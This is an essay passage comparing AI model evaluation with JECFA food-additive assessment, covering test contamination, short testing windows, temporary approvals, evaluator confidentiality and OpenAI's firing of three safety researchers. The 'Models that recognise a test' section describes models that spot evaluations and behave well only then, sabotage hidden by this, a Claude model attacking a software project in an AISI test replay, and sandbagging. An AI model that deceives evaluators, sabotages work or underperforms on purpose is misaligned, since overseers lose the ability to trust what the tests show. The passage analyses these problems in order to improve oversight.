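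The left-hand column has problems too. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that developers may train a model on questions and answers from earlier tests, sometimes by accident, and tend to aim for better results on tests they know about. Even without these problems, he writes, it is often unclear whether a score of 90% is excellent or merely good. Measurements in milligrams don't have this difficulty. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, similarly doubt that fixed sets of questions measure what they are supposed to measure. Their group included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, so some people inside the industry share this doubt.

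The gap is narrower for some risks than for others. Hacking is common and companies count some of their losses, so Anterola and colleagues could at least attempt an estimate in dollars. For biological weapons, trials with a harmless virus can measure how much a model helps novices, and the results of several such trials with different models would start to form something like a dose–response curve. But the trials would be slow and expensive, and developers might have replaced most of the models before researchers had enough data points to draw the curve.

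Toxicological evidence has limits too. The National Academies' dioxin example showed how widely estimates can differ when scientists extend a dose-response curve to low doses, and results in rats may not hold for people. But toxicologists are usually arguing about the shape of the curve, whereas an AI standard-setter has to pick a threshold with hardly any curve to work from. Its choice will therefore depend more on judgement than a Codex limit does.

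### Models that recognise a test

Unlike rats in an experiment, some AI models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in testing but behave differently once people are using it.

A simple calculation shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of the tasks people gave it in real use, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see sabotage in only 2% of cases:

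10% × 20% = 2%

If the next version recognised 95% of tests as tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.5% even though the model was no safer. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that figure, but it would still be too low.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project during a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate therefore doesn't show whether they were better behaved or better at spotting the test.

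Developers don't need to intend any of this. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that companies and their models both adapt to what evaluators look for, because the competitive industry that builds the models also measures them.

Deeper access would help. An evaluator who can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers may find a remark that the situation looks like a test. Uuk notes that METR, lacking such access, had to admit in 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance). But *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text, and calls for governments to set minimum standards for readable reasoning.

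Nobody has fully solved this problem, but a standard-setter could ask assessors to report how often a model seemed to recognise the test, and to give the results with and without those cases. That wouldn't catch a model that recognised the test without showing it, but it would keep readers from taking a drop like the one in the example as simply good news.

### Twenty-two months or less than a week

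CCFA asked for the new review of aspartame in September 2021, and JECFA reached its conclusion in July 2023, about 22 months later. Zilpaterol took longer. It went onto the priority list in 2012, and JECFA recommended its residue limits in 2015.

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues, who write that evaluators across the industry have typically had days rather than weeks. An assessment on JECFA's timetable would be too slow to be useful. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 between April and September 2026, so a 22-month review would have ended long after customers had moved to newer models.

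The comparison is a little unfair to both sides. Much of the delay in food assessments comes from waiting for a place on the agenda and for companies to submit data, and a new rat study takes two years and can't be sped up. FAO and WHO can move faster in an emergency. When Swedish scientists announced in April 2002 that frying and baking produce acrylamide, a probable carcinogen, the two agencies had convened experts in Geneva by June. JECFA's full evaluation followed in 2005.

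Many AI tests take only hours or days to run, so assessors need far less than two years, but they need time to write new tests, find the mistakes in them and run them again. A short test period also allows fewer attempts. If a model fails at a practice attack in all 10 attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%. With 100 failures in 100 attempts, that limit drops to about 3%.

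Embedded evaluators have had longer (METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic, for example), and they can also examine models still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, because it is one of the organisations developers now invite in. The argument is still a good one, and it exposes a weakness in the analogy, because an AI model, unlike a sweetener, can do harm before it is released.

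### What JECFA does with incomplete evidence

JECFA has several ways of giving an answer before it is certain, and some would transfer to AI better than its timetable would.

JECFA's most useful tool for handling incomplete evidence is probably the temporary acceptable daily intake (ADI). JECFA sets one when the evidence is good enough to show that a substance is safe for a few years, but not for a lifetime. It normally uses a larger safety factor than for an ordinary ADI and sets a deadline for the missing data. If the highest harmless dose in animals were 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the ordinary factor of 100 would give an ADI of 2 milligrams per kilogram. A factor of 200 would give a temporary ADI of 1 milligram per kilogram, which the sponsor could get raised to 2 by finishing the research.

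An AI agency could likewise let a developer sell a model to vetted customers for six months while assessors completed a second trial. If the results didn't arrive by then, the permission would lapse, so delay would hurt the company that can supply the evidence. This arrangement wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the agency couldn't get the copies back.

Scheduled re-evaluation would help with results that go out of date. Under a Codex programme, pesticide assessments come up for review after about 15 years. For AI, certain events would also have to trigger a review. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true, for instance because the developer has given the model new tools.

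JECFA's specification for each additive also stops a company from winning approval for one substance and selling another. Early AI evaluations had no equivalent. According to a passage from OpenAI that METR quotes, the team that became METR tested several versions of GPT-4 before its release but never had the final one, which was better at solving problems. An assessment should at least say exactly which version of a model it covers, and with which software and safeguards.

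JECFA's quicker procedure for low-risk cases is harder for AI assessors to copy. JECFA evaluated about 2,500 flavourings partly by grouping them by chemical structure and comparing people's intake with a level safe for similar substances. The EU's Code of Practice has a comparable shortcut for models that resemble one already shown to be safe. But AI researchers have nothing like toxicologists' decades of data on how well structure predicts harm, and a modest change in training or supporting software can greatly change what a model can do.

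### Freedom to report what they find

Standard-setters need to see the evidence behind an assessment. JECFA publishes a report on each meeting and longer summaries of the studies behind it. The unpublished studies that companies submit remain confidential, so outsiders can't check everything. But the committee writes its own conclusions, and the companies don't edit them.

AI evaluators started from a much weaker position. METR describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, in which it had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs". It asked people not to call the pilots audits.

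Reports have since become common, but confidentiality still limits what evaluators can say. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels. It refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. Under METR's policy, as described in February 2026, staff should not use private information when commenting on developers, except to make certain specific points. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model could reveal something confidential.

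Developers would probably not give METR access without confidentiality rules. But under these rules, a researcher who hears a politician repeat something false about an unreleased model may have to keep quiet until METR can publish an official report.

A developer that reviews a draft may correct mistakes, remove secrets or change the conclusions, and only the last is clearly improper. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a set opportunity to correct facts while protecting the conclusions from their influence. The public might get a shortened version, but the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report. This would have helped with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because a regulator could have read the evidence that the company redacted, even if competitors couldn't. The EU's arrangement is similar, since its appointed experts must keep information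 confidential but work for an authority that can act on it.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators be allowed to tell the public what access they had, what terms they agreed to, and where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Even with such terms in a contract, a developer that dislikes a report can still decline to invite the evaluator back, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address that pressure.

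#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

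The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was being dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. All three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

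OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Outsiders still can't tell who is right. Korbak could have had a duty to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not allowed to share. OpenAI could have applied a genuine rule more harshly because the information was embarrassing. Korbak's account of the METR contact concerns only his own dismissal, so it doesn't explain the other two dismissals.

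Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who has read about the case may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question, because the public still doesn't know what the three did wrong. Before each assessment, OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down who may talk to the evaluator and what they may share. It already lets Transluce take access disputes to the board committee that oversees safety, and it could offer the same route to an employee accused of telling an evaluator too much.
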